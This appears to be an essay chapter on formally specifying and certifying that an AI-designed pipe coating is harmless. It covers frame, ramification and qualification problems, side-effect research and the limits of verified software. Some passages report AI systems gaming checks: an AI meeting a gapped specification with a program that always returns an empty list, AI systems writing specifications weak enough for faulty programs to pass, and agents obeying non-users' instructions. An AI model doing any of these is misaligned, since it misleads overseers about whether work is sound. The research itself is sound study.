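### Slow water

The water utility's coating can harm people through a similar chain. Suppose that the coating is thick enough to narrow the pipe. In a network with several routes, more of the water then goes another way, and the flow in the coated pipe slows down. If few people draw water from that pipe, the water stands in it, and if the water is also warm, bacteria grow. The world model has an effect axiom that coating a pipe narrows it, and three causal laws:

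narrow(w) causes slow(w)

slow(w) ∧ quiet(w) causes standing(w)

standing(w) ∧ warm(w) causes growth(w)

A pipe is quiet if few people draw water from it. To keep the example small, suppose that no action in the model changes the demand or the temperature, and that nothing clears the bacteria. McIlraith's conversion then gives, after simplification,

growth(w, do(a, s)) ↔ growth(w, s) ∨ (a = coat(w) ∧ quiet(w, s) ∧ warm(w, s))

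We can check this by working backwards. New growth requires water that has just begun to stand in a warm pipe. That requires a flow that has just slowed in a quiet pipe, which in turn requires a pipe that has just narrowed. Only coating narrows a pipe.

None of the four premises mentions both coating and bacteria, yet the AI system will fail to prove that the coating is safe in warm, quiet pipes, and will have to change the recipe or limit its use. This helps considerably in specifying harms, because the utility needs to forbid only the bacteria, and not the narrower bore or the slower flow, which do no harm by themselves. The laws also apply to a new valve or a new kind of joint, since they do not refer to coatings. Lin's 2003 paper counts this independence from particular actions among the advantages of general laws. Weld and Etzioni, who banned such laws from their planner, would have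 had to include the growth of bacteria in the description of coating a pipe.

Now remove the law that slow flow in a quiet pipe makes water stand. The conversion gives

growth(w, do(a, s)) ↔ growth(w, s)

From this formula, the system can prove that the coating never makes bacteria grow. Removing either of the other two laws has the same result. If each law in a chain had a 95% chance of being in the model, independently of the others, a chain of three laws would be complete about 86% of the time and a chain of ten about 60%. Chains can easily be long. In one of Thielscher's examples, somebody flips a switch and a light goes out. A person in the dark room runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television, and the television implodes and triggers the fire alarm.

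McIlraith acknowledged that the completeness assumption may not hold in every domain, but thought it reasonable for industrial artifacts with a fixed number of components and a controlled environment. A power plant's feedwater system fits this description much better than a city's water mains, because residents replace taps, builders add branches, and bacteria arrive with the water. In a companion paper on diagnosing faulty machines, *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* (1997), McIlraith warns that any model-based reasoning is only as good as its model.

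The conversion also requires that the laws contain no loops. This too holds for many machines, but not for a pipe in which bacterial growth on the wall narrows the pipe further. Adding the law that growth causes narrowing creates a loop, so the method does not apply. Lin's 2003 paper shows the difficulty with the simplest such law, that p causes p. If p was false before an action, the axioms do not determine whether it is true afterwards.

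Gustafsson and Doherty avoid this problem when the effect comes strictly later than the cause, which is realistic for bacteria because they take time to grow. They illustrate delayed effects with the room that becomes stuffy two moments after something blocks both of its ducts. In their first version, the room stayed stuffy forever, even after somebody cleared a duct, because no rule let the air become fresh again. They point out that adding another rule fixes this. Their missing rule would cause needless alarm, but a missing rule about standing water leads to a certificate for a harmful coating.

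### The potato

McCarthy's potato in the tailpipe became the standard example of the qualification problem. Sensible drivers don't check for potatoes, and checking would not guarantee that the tailpipe stayed clear. As Thielscher points out, somebody could put a potato there while the driver walks to the front door. If "there is no potato in the tailpipe" were an ordinary precondition for driving, a program would have to prove it before every journey and so could never start one.

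Several researchers proposed to collect all such obstacles under one predicate, disabled. Ginsberg and Smith write the idea roughly as follows, where p is the ordinary precondition of action a, and c is its result:

holds(p, s) ∧ ¬disabled(a, s) → holds(c, do(a, s))

Separate axioms list what disables the action. For starting a car, one might list a potato in the tailpipe. By default, the program assumes that nothing disables an action, as McCarthy had assumed for the rowboat, so it can plan a journey without checking for a potato.

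Ginsberg and Smith found that the list of obstacles to an action depends on the indirect effects of actions. Suppose a robot cannot move block A to a place where block B already stands. If a rod joins A to B, moving A also pushes B out of the way, and B is no longer an obstacle. If block C stands behind B, B cannot move, so the robot again cannot move A. Each complication requires a longer axiom about what disables a move. They preferred to work out an action's result first and then reject the action if the result violates a general law, such as that two blocks cannot be in the same place.

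But a general law does not determine whether an obstacle stops the action or gives way to it. An engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, so when the driver turns the key with a potato in the exhaust, either the engine fails to start or it blows the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato in an exhaust nozzle of the space shuttle would surely not prevent a launch. They therefore require somebody to mark, for each action, which laws can block it. The suitcase example required the same kind of knowledge, which has to come from someone who understands the mechanism.

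### A potato too heavy to lift

Assuming that as few actions as possible are disabled can also give the wrong answer. Lifschitz discovered this problem in 1987, and *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) illustrates it with an example in which somebody puts a potato in a car's tailpipe and then tries to start the car. We expect the potato to go in and the car not to start.

In this story, the only disabled action is starting the car. In another story, the potato is too heavy to lift, so it never gets into the tailpipe and the car starts. Here too, exactly one action is disabled, so a program that minimises abnormalities accepts both stories, as it did with the gun that unloads itself, and cannot predict that the car will fail to start. Logicians call the second story an anomalous model.

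Thielscher's version with a robot has even worse results. If the robot glues a block to a table, it should then be unable to move the block. One can avoid that later abnormality by supposing instead that the block was immovable from the start, that the gripper was broken or that the glue was unusable. Each action is impossible in at least one of the minimal models, which leaves the robot "paralyzed".

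A model of the coating could fail in the same way. Suppose the cured film shields bacteria behind it from disinfectant, so flushing the pipe no longer kills them. A program that minimises failures would also allow an outcome in which the film fails to cure for no known reason and the flushing works, so it could not predict that the coating protects the bacteria.

Thielscher traced the error, like the one about the gun, to the neglect of causes. The potato in the tailpipe explains why the car does not start, but nothing explains why a potato should be too heavy to lift. He therefore treats "this action is disabled" as a fluent that we assume is false at the start and that changes only if something causes it to. Nothing disables putting the potato in the tailpipe, so that action succeeds. The potato then clogs the tailpipe, which disables starting the car. The heavy-potato explanation is ruled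 out because it requires an abnormality at the start for which there is no evidence.

Shoham's earlier proposal, to prefer that abnormalities happen as late as possible, also gives the right answer here. Thielscher objects that this approach cannot handle actions with uncertain results. His example is a car parked in a neighbourhood where a "tail pipe marauder" is at large. After a while there may or may not be a potato in the tailpipe, and the driver should not conclude that there isn't one. Thielscher's rules allow both outcomes. A utility faces the same uncertainty about whether a plumber will cut into a coated pipe, and a certificate that assumed this would not happen would be much less useful.

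Obstacles of this type can make an action impossible or cause it to produce the wrong result. Thielscher calls the second kind weak qualifications, and most of the conditions on the coating are of this kind. For example, a crew can spray a damp wall without difficulty, but the film may not stick.

### What the language cannot describe

Thielscher's repair deals with obstacles whose causes somebody has written down. It does not help with the obstacles that Ginsberg and Smith set aside, which "cannot be described within the existing ontology or language of a system". A system's ontology is the set of things and properties that its language can refer to. Ginsberg and Smith had a word for the potato, so it is not such a case for them. But a model of a car that has no terms for the exhaust, or for anything that might block it, cannot include the potato among the obstacles, however well it handles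 the ones it does include.

Such cases hardly arise in a closed setting. Thielscher mentions Shakey, an early robot that pushed toy blocks in an artificial environment where nothing unexpected could interfere. Its designers had chosen the objects, so any obstacle was an arrangement of things they had already described. An open world also contains objects and causes that the description leaves out, and when one of these makes an action fail, the language cannot describe what happened. For the coating, the cause might be a microbe that feeds on the film, or an electric current leaking into the ground from a tram line. Once someone thinks of such a cause, they can add it to the model, but the obstacles that nobody has thought of remain outside it.

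The predicate "disabled" can cover any obstacle, including those that nobody can name, so one can write that if nothing disables the coating, no bacteria will grow. If the proof assumes by default that nothing does, the conclusion depends on what its writers happened not to know, and a new fact can overturn it. That is acceptable for a driver planning a journey, but a utility that buys a certificate expects something firmer. Alternatively, the certificate can state "nothing disables the coating" as a condition. The proof is then sound, but the utility cannot check the condition without a list of what would violate it.

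Thielscher did consider how an agent should respond to such an obstacle, and calls an action's failure "miraculous" when the agent has excluded every cause it can describe. Such failures may come and go without any change in the agent's description. The agent should accept this explanation only when no ordinary one is available. This is sensible advice for a robot that has just dropped a block and can try again, but a utility cannot use it to predict that a coating will fail.

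A more detailed description sometimes helps. Ginsberg and Smith note that if we describe blocks in terms of forces and accelerations, we can work out whether an obstructed block stops, pushes the other block aside or breaks. But they add that the problem remains unless the description is so detailed that no action can ever fail. Schubert also concedes, in *Explanation Closure*, that enriching the world one describes is likely to require changes to the axioms about what can change a fluent. For example, the axiom that a wall changes colour only if somebody paints or papers it must be revised for a world where somebody may also spray, tile or panel the wall, or its surface may decay.

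The view is more convincing about unforeseen conditions than about indirect effects. Since the 1990s, logicians have had workable methods for deriving an indirect harm when every link is in the model, as with the bacteria. They cannot derive an unforeseen condition, because nothing in the model implies it. Indirect effects remain difficult because the model may lack a link that nobody foresaw. The completeness assumption in Reiter's solution to the frame problem already left this gap, so the difficulty did not begin with the ramification and qualification problems.

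### Cold water only

A designer can reply that an artifact need not be safe everywhere. In the small model, bacteria grow only if the coated pipe is both warm and quiet, so the utility could approve the coating only for pipes that carry cold water, or only for busy ones. The AI system can prove that the coating causes no growth under either restriction. The reply is strong because a short list of permitted conditions can exclude obstacles that nobody has thought of. If an unknown microbe attacks the film only in warm water, the cold-water rule protects people from it.

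But a restriction protects them only if it mentions the right property. A temperature limit does nothing about a microbe that thrives in the cold. The utility could be more cautious and allow the coating only in pipes like those in which engineers have tested it. But any two pipes differ, for example in their depth, the soil around them or the source of the water, and deciding which differences matter requires the knowledge that the restriction was supposed to make unnecessary.

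The restriction must also hold for as long as the coating is in the ground. A busy pipe becomes quiet when the factory at the end of it closes, just as someone can put a potato in a tailpipe after the driver has checked it. Somebody would have to notice the closure, remember the restriction and act on it. Each step can fail, for reasons that nobody can list in full.

The coating itself may break the condition. Suppose the utility allows it only in pipes where water never stands. An engineer inspects a pipe, sees that the water is moving and approves the work. The coating then narrows the pipe, which slows the flow until the water begins to stand. To rule this out, the system has to prove that the condition still holds after all the coating's indirect effects, and the proof needs the law that links slow flow to standing water. If the model lacks that law, the system will wrongly certify that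 the restriction holds.

Finally, a rule about where people install the coating does not limit where its effects go. The water flows on into pipes that the rule does not cover, and into the homes of people who may be more vulnerable than assumed in the model. Power plant operators can come close to meeting all these requirements because they control the whole feedwater system and can watch it constantly. A city utility would have to monitor temperature and flow in a buried pipe for decades, and would still have to assume that those were the right things to monitor.

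## The view that forbidding harm differs from describing what stays the same

The water utility can use a single formula in two ways. In its world model,

lead(w, do(a, s)) = lead(w, s)

is a prediction that no action changes the lead content of the water in pipe w. In its harm specification, the same formula is a prohibition on changing it. On this view, the two uses have so little in common that the comparison with the frame problem misleads. The utility also needs to mention only the changes that people mind, and which changes those are is not a question about actions at all.

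### When the lead rises

Suppose that a crew coats a pipe and the lead content goes up. The formula was false if it was a frame axiom, but if it was a prohibition, it still stands and the designer has to correct the coating, as a programmer has to correct code that violates a frame condition. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's framework for software requirements puts statements of how the surroundings are in the indicative mood and statements of how they should be in the optative. A prohibition can also be one-sided. The utility would replace the equals sign with ≤ because nobody objects to less lead, whereas the sign that makes a prediction true doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

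Mistakes in frame axioms and prohibitions also have different consequences. McCarthy and Hayes noticed the missing frame axiom in the telephone example because it made the proof fail. A missing prohibition makes the proof easier, so nobody has a reason to look for it. An extra frame axiom may be false, and a program could then use it to prove false statements. An extra prohibition may rule out some good coatings, but it cannot make a certificate false. A careful author therefore leaves out a frame axiom when in doubt, but includes a doubtful prohibition.

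### Six fluents out of forty

A coating makes the pipe wall smoother and changes its colour, and nobody objects to either change. Perhaps only 6 of the 40 fluents in the utility's model matter to anyone: the water's lead content, chlorine content, acidity and taste, the pressure at the tap, and the growth of bacteria. If so, six clauses are enough to forbid harm, compared with the 185 frame axioms needed to describe what stays the same.

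Treating all changes alike can even do harm. Lindner and colleagues, in their paper on penalties for changing the environment, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some possible reactions give off harmless oxygen and others poisons. The system may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Adjusting the penalty doesn't help, because a large one shuts the plant down and a smaller one leaves the risk of poison.

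*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains an early machine learning proposal to separate side effects from the task. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Amodei and colleagues argued that an objective covering only the cleaning implies indifference to everything else, and that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". The paper mentions the frame problem only in a footnote, as something that "seems related".

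Amodei and colleagues expected constraints on side effects to be similar from task to task. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They therefore suggested training the side-effect component with its own parameters, over many tasks, and keeping it when the task changes. If the same holds for artifacts, the utility can write its six clauses once and reuse them for valves and joints. Nobody could reuse a frame axiom about coating a pipe this way, because it concerns only that action.

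One benchmark grades the two parts separately. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 AI models everyday tasks in simulated apps. One program checked whether the agent had completed the task, and another recorded damage, including any attempt to change something in an app that the task did not require. Lia and Dipta did not have to list the harms that a change in the wrong app might cause.

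### An unbroken vase

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues seem to disagree about the length of the list. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), they wrote that a designer has to specify what to do and also "the much larger space of what not to do". But six clauses can exclude a very large space. Suppose that each of the 40 fluents has two possible values, and that six of the fluents matter, each with one harmful value. A random state then has a 1 in 64 chance of avoiding all six harms. This fits Shah and Krasheninnikov's remark in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019) that most of the ways a house could be different are not very desirable. But if the starting state is harmless, changing one random fluent does harm only 15% of the time. Changing three, as each action in the utility's model does, would do harm about 39% of the time.

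Shah and colleagues called the unstated part of a task its "frame properties", by analogy with the frame problem and with frame conditions in software. Designers forget these properties because the world already has them. Nobody thinks to mention vases in a room where every vase is intact. But people have been arranging the room to suit themselves, so a robot can infer some of what they want from how it finds the room, including from the intact vases.

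In the main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. To illustrate the inference with made-up numbers, suppose that someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on one walk in ten. After 50 walks, it would still be intact with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If Alice cared, it would almost certainly be intact, which is nearly 200 times as likely as if she didn't.

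The full method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this for many features at once. Let f(s) be a list of features of state s, such as the number of broken vases, and let θ be a list of weights, one per feature. Alice's reward in s is the weighted sum θᵀf(s). The method assumes that she tends to choose actions that bring her more reward, and chooses more reliably when more is at stake. The probability that she leaves the room in the state s₀ is then a sum over every history τ that could have ended there:

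p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The robot looks for the weights that make this probability as high as possible. It starts with a guess and works out, for each possible history, which adjustment to θ would make Alice's behaviour more likely. It then averages the adjustments, giving more weight to the more probable histories, and repeats the process. Finally, it combines the result with the reward that the designer specified:

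θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

The number λ determines how much the designer's instruction counts.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds against three alternatives: following the instruction alone, penalising any change to the features, and a 2018 method by Krakovna and colleagues that penalises a robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. The table shows which robots behaved as Alice wanted when given her starting point.

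| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Toy train that moves by itself | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples to pick, no instruction | no | no | no | yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the instruction covers it | yes | if the penalty is small | if the penalty is small | yes |
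| Train needs a battery, and the instruction omits it | no | no | no | yes |
| Vase that Alice never passed | no | yes | yes | no |

In the toy train test, the robot that was penalized for every change immediately broke the train to keep it in one place. In the battery tests, the inferring robot saw that a battery was missing and the train was running. It concluded both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the evidence fitted both wishes. When the robot overestimated how long Alice had been acting, it still worked out what not to do but became worse at inferring tasks. For example, if it assumed that she had picked only two apples in a hundred steps, it would conclude that she did not want apples much.

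The last row of the table is the most important for a new material. Alice's route never took her near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it, and the robot broke it. A robot that did not know where she had started avoided the vase, because some of the routes it considered would have taken her past it. Shah and colleagues give a larger-scale example in which people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it does so in spite of what they do, so the method would not infer that they want it.

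They also acknowledge that the method assumes the robot knows exactly how its world works and has a hand-written list of features. The wishes it infers can also conflict with its instructions, because Alice's arrangements mostly suggest that she wants things left as they are. They suggest separating the reward for Alice's own task, such as reaching a door, from the frame conditions she shares with other people, such as keeping vases whole. The robot would then adopt only the frame conditions, but they leave open how to separate the two.

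In a sequel, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the sum over all histories with learned models that run backwards in time from the observed state. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, their program learned to balance too, although it sometimes fell over. When the cheetah had to run backwards, a much simpler rule, keeping the state similar to the snapshot, scored 12,443 against 5,730 for the full method. The backward-in-time models were hard to train, and the method assumes that one person arranged everything. It also cannot infer how clean someone would like their room to be if they have been too busy to clean it. The new experiments mainly tested skill learning, so they add little evidence about avoiding harm.

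In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) object that the original method requires knowledge of how an environment works to determine whether people have arranged it to suit themselves. They classify it as a method for frequent, observable side effects, but a coating's worst effects may be rare and hidden. In the more recent *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026), a model uses images from a home robot's camera to decide whether the robot should clean, wait or return to its dock, without reconstructing the room's past.

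The utility's water network, like Alice's room, contains evidence of what people want. Its engineers add chlorine every day, which shows that they want it in the water. But nobody has put this coating in a pipe before, so whatever it would damage may have survived only because nothing has threatened it. The evidence is therefore weakest for new harms that the coating would introduce.

### Golf clubs and tips

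Even a complete description of what a coating changes would not determine which changes are harms. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a person's utility u(o) for an outcome o and a default utility d. An event harms the person if u(o) < d and the event, rather than some alternative, caused o instead of an outcome o′ with higher utility.

Beckers and colleagues compare two stories. In one, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. In the other, he considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The stories have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. But Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, while a waiter in the United States depends on tips. With suitable defaults, only the waiter suffers harm, and a waiter in a country where nobody expects a tip does not. Beckers and colleagues give no general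 recipe for choosing the default d, and they regard room for disagreement about it as an advantage of their definition.

The definition also covers harm by omission, such as failing to water a neighbour's plants after promising to. Suppose an old pipe has released lead for years and a new coating does nothing to stop it. The coating satisfies a clause that forbids any rise in the water's lead content. But if the residents were entitled to expect clean water, choosing this coating over one that would have sealed in the lead harmed them. A rule that things stay as they are cannot capture this harm, because the lead content stayed the same.

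Sometimes the harm depends on who wanted the change. In one of Lia and Dipta's tests, a user asks an agent to set a particular new password, and an acquaintance named Michael emails to suggest another. Setting either password is the same kind of action, but only the user has the authority to choose it. Instructions from people other than the user made agents fail 42.2% of the tasks they had otherwise completed. Values can also conflict. In *RobotValues* (2026), several AI models choosing actions for household robots put safety and accommodation above privacy. The utility faces a similar conflict because chlorine kills bacteria but spoils the taste of the water. No successor state axiom can determine how to balance killing bacteria against preserving the taste.

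### Two drugs with the same death rate

The most direct reply is that somebody has to check a prohibition, and checking it in advance requires a prediction. To prove that the lead content never rises, the AI system must derive the lead content after every sequence of actions. The utility's prohibition, or a stronger formula, must therefore follow from the model as a prediction. If the model is wrong about lead, the certificate that relies on it is wrong too.

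A short list of harms does not allow for a short model either. In the slow-water example, the proof about bacteria relied on the pipe's bore, the flow, the demand, the temperature and whether the water was standing, none of which is among the six fluents people care about. Saisubramanian and colleagues name the qualification and ramification problems among the reasons agents' models leave out details that matter.

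Judging whether somebody did harm requires prediction even after the event. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. But half of the patients killed by the second drug would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first drug harms none. Because the survival rates are the same, distinguishing the drugs requires a causal model of what would have happened without treatment.

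This reply does not apply to some prohibitions, because one can check them by observation. Lia and Dipta's grader reads the final state of the apps and a log of what the agent did, so it does not have to predict either. The utility could similarly measure lead in a test pipe, but it wants to know what the water will contain decades from now, before it buries the coating under a street.

### Hair on the floor

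The list of harms may also be less settled than it looks, since people sometimes learn what they care about only when they lose it. Saisubramanian and colleagues collected cases of side effects discovered after a product was in use, but these support the reply less than they seem to. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and sucked it in. They also describe a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because its designers did not tell it to slow down for puddles. People already objected to having their hair pulled and to getting soaked. The designers failed to predict how their machines could cause these harms.

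The sound of the water in the pipe, which looked like a waste of a reviewer's time, is a better example for the utility. Crews can find leaks in buried pipes by listening for them, so a coating that muffles the sound could let a leak run for months. Hardly anyone would put sound on a list of six things that matter. One could answer that the utility cared about leaks all along and should have listed those instead, which keeps the list short by making its terms broader. The broadest clause might be that nobody's health gets worse, which covers lead, bacteria and substances nobody has thought of. But proving it requires laws that connect every effect of the coating to human health. A clause about lead is much easier to prove but protects people only from lead.

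One compromise is to ask people only when the need arises. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an agent first treats every feature it is unsure about as locked. If it cannot complete its task that way, it asks a person which features it may change. The utility could similarly forbid changes to all 40 fluents and lift a ban only when a design requires it. If the model had a fluent for the sound of the pipe, an engineer would have to consider that sound before a coating altered it. The engineer might still approve the change without thinking of leaks.

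The view is right that a harm specification needs value judgements, which the logic of action was never meant to supply, and that it can be far shorter than a list of everything that stays the same. But making those judgements doesn't remove the need to predict what the artifact will do. Even after residents tell the utility how much lead they will accept, someone must determine whether the coating releases any.

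## Whether a model can name everything that matters

An AI system that certifies a coating relies on the world model for its answer about lead. Views differ first on whether anyone can close such a model, that is, complete its vocabulary and causal laws so that nothing relevant is missing. McIlraith thought this reasonable for industrial machinery with a fixed number of components. Fodor held that anything one knows could turn out to be relevant, so no list of terms would be safe. The worth of a certificate depends on who is right, because a proof covers only what its model describes.

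### Lead from the old joints

Let T be the world model, including the recipe for the coating, and let H be a harm. The certificate is a proof that

T ⊨ ¬H

This means that H does not happen in any world where all the sentences in T are true. The proof checker does not test whether those sentences are true of the pipes under the city.

Suppose H is that some sequence of the model's five actions leaves more lead in the water of pipe w than there was at the start. T contains the axiom

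lead(w, do(a, s)) = lead(w, s)

The proof is by induction. The lead content is unchanged after zero actions, and the axiom implies that if it is unchanged after n actions, it is unchanged after n + 1, so it never rises. The utility then files the certificate and coats its pipes.

Years later, chemists discover that the disinfectant reacts with the film to form an acid, which dissolves lead from the joints between old pipes. T lacked this law, which we can call C:

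coated(w, s) → lead(w, do(flush(w), s)) > lead(w, s)

The proof contains no mistake, and adding C does not break it, because classical logic is monotonic. T and C together still imply ¬H. They also imply H, and every other sentence, because they contradict each other. Once a crew has coated a pipe and flushed it, T implies that the lead content is the same and C implies that it is higher. If C is true, T is false. The false sentence is the axiom about lead, which was in T only because of the completeness assumption. With r for the amount of lead that one flush releases, the corrected axiom is

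lead(w, do(a, s)) = lead(w, s) + r, if a = flush(w) and coated(w, s)

lead(w, do(a, s)) = lead(w, s), otherwise

The corrected model implies H, since coating a pipe and flushing it once is enough to raise the lead.

A program that used the no-change default would have handled the discovery better. Given C, it would stop assuming that flushing a coated pipe does not change the lead content, and it would withdraw its conclusion that the coating is safe. The filed certificate is a finished proof about T, so a checker will still accept it in fifty years. Unlike an engineer's signature, though, a formal proof records which axioms it uses, so a utility with thousands of certificates could have a computer find every one that relies on the old axiom about lead, but only after somebody has noticed the lead.

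The chemists could write C in the model's existing terms, without a term for the acid or the joints. A missing term for the harm is more serious. If the film releases a substance that disrupts hormones, and the model has no fluent for that substance or for anyone's health, nobody can state H in the model's language. The program with the default is then no better than the certificate, because nobody can enter what has happened. Ginsberg and Smith had set aside obstacles of this kind.

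### Ten thousand taps

Nobody has to name the harms under a clause that forbids all other changes, but somebody still has to choose the properties that must not change. Fodor calls every particle a "fridgeon" while his refrigerator is on, so switching it off changes every particle in the universe. Whether most things stay the same therefore depends on which properties one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a problem about metaphysics rather than logic.

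The same trick works on the utility's model. Coating a pipe changes 3 of the 40 fluents, so 92.5% of them stay the same. If we add a fluent for each of the city's 10,000 taps, each true when the number of coated pipes in the city is odd, then coating one more pipe changes all the added fluents too. That makes 10,003 of 10,040, or more than 99%, though the water is exactly as it was before.

A clause demanding that nothing else change rules out every coating if every property counts. If only the model's fluents count, the clause forbids changes only to the other fluents on that list. Engineers would rightly leave the odd-number fluents off the list without much thought, but they might just as quickly leave off the sound of the water, which repair crews use to find leaks. A missing property is harder to notice than an absurd one because it makes the clause easier to satisfy, whereas an absurd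 property makes the clause reject every design, so somebody will soon find it and delete it.

The encyclopedia entry compares the question of what principle excludes fridgeons with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman's word "grue" applies to green things before some future time t and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green". Similarly, ten years of clean tests fit both the claim that a coating is harmless and the claim that it is harmless only for ten years. To choose between these claims, an engineer has to know the chemistry of how the coating ages. Fodor's examples show that we cannot choose the right properties by logic alone, but they do not show that the choice is arbitrary.

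### Sixteen bugs in proved programs

Most of the evidence about proofs with incomplete models comes from software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each program had a machine-checked proof of correctness. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and running tests in which the network and disk misbehaved in permitted ways.

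| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code linking the proved part to its surroundings | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | No clause required a server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | After an internal crash, a tool reported that a program had passed |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data, are notoriously hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months. In four widely used systems without such proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The proofs evidently helped, but they relied on assumptions about the programs' surroundings, and some of those were false. One program assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice. When a message did arrive twice,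 the server applied an old update again and could overwrite a newer one.

The missing clause about repeated requests is the closest parallel to a missing clause in a harm specification. The program carried out each request only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, and the program still passed verification. Its developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the standard requirement differently.

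This suggested testing for missing clauses by disabling parts of a program and seeing whether the proof still succeeds. The utility could test the coating's specification in a similar way. If the AI system can remove an ingredient and still prove that the coating meets the specification, either the ingredient is useless or it serves a purpose that no clause mentions. The test won't reveal a missing clause about a harm that the recipe does nothing to prevent.

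A flaw in Wi-Fi security shows how long such a gap can last. Researchers proved that the WPA2 handshake, in which a device and a network agree on a key, had certain security properties. Years later, in 2017, others discovered that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which weakened the encryption. The proof was still correct, but it did not model when a device installs the key. The earlier researchers had good reason to simplify, because the standard runs to more than three thousand pages and its parts interact in subtle ways. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attack, which was already known by then.

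The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, publish the assumptions behind their proofs. *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, that the hardware works as the model predicts, that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct, and that no attached device overwrites the system's memory. The developers consider such a list a strength, because people can check a few specific assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. However, the proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which they could, and the developers know that the model omits timing. In the argument about memory, they write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions", since nothing in the proof ensures that the list of conditions is complete.

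Proofs written by AI systems have the same limits. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent tried to break the program with more than 105 million tests. The tests found no memory errors in the proved code, but they did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and the other was in the underlying software that every Lean program relies on. Even the proof checker has to be assumed correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) illustrates this with a bug in Lean that has since been fixed.

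### The empty list

AI systems increasingly write the specification too, and a verifier doesn't check whether the specification requires enough. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a verifier will accept an empty specification. In an example from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), an AI model had to write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Because the specification had a gap, the model satisfied it with a program that always returns an empty list.

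In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a verifier's approval can mean little. They rebuilt an existing system for generating verified programs and ran it on simple programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification. These figures make AI systems look worse than they are, because the instructions had not asked for postconditions, and a useful postcondition need not refer to a separate specification. But Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that required such a reference, and 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

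*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic study, using 500 real problems from existing software projects. Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, wrote a formal specification for each repair, and three AI auditors then looked for faults in it. On average, 56% of the specifications passed the audit. The auditors rarely found one that would accept a faulty version of a function it modelled. The most common failure, in 42.5% of cases, was omitting part of the behaviour the repair had to cover. The model solved about 95% of the problems when given a correct specification, compared with 85% without one, but writing its own specification did not improve its results.

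The result suggests that this model, at least, leaves things out more often than it describes them wrongly. Having the same system write both the design and the specification adds another danger. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that AI systems given a faulty program may write a specification weak enough for the program to pass. An AI system that has already chosen a coating might likewise leave out a clause that the coating would violate, whether or not anyone intended the omission.

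### What a buried pipe lacks

In these cases the proved parts mostly held up, and the problems came from surroundings nobody had modelled correctly or requirements nobody had written. A certificate for a coating could fail in the same ways, but we can't infer how often from the software studies, because a pipe differs from a program in relevant ways.

A programming language's definition fixes what each instruction does, as long as the hardware and compiler work. A proof about a program can follow from that definition, and only the program's links to the outside world need separate checking. No such definition exists for a coating, whose reactions with water, metal and disinfectant are all facts about the outside world. The whole coating is therefore comparable to the code that links a program to the outside world, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs.

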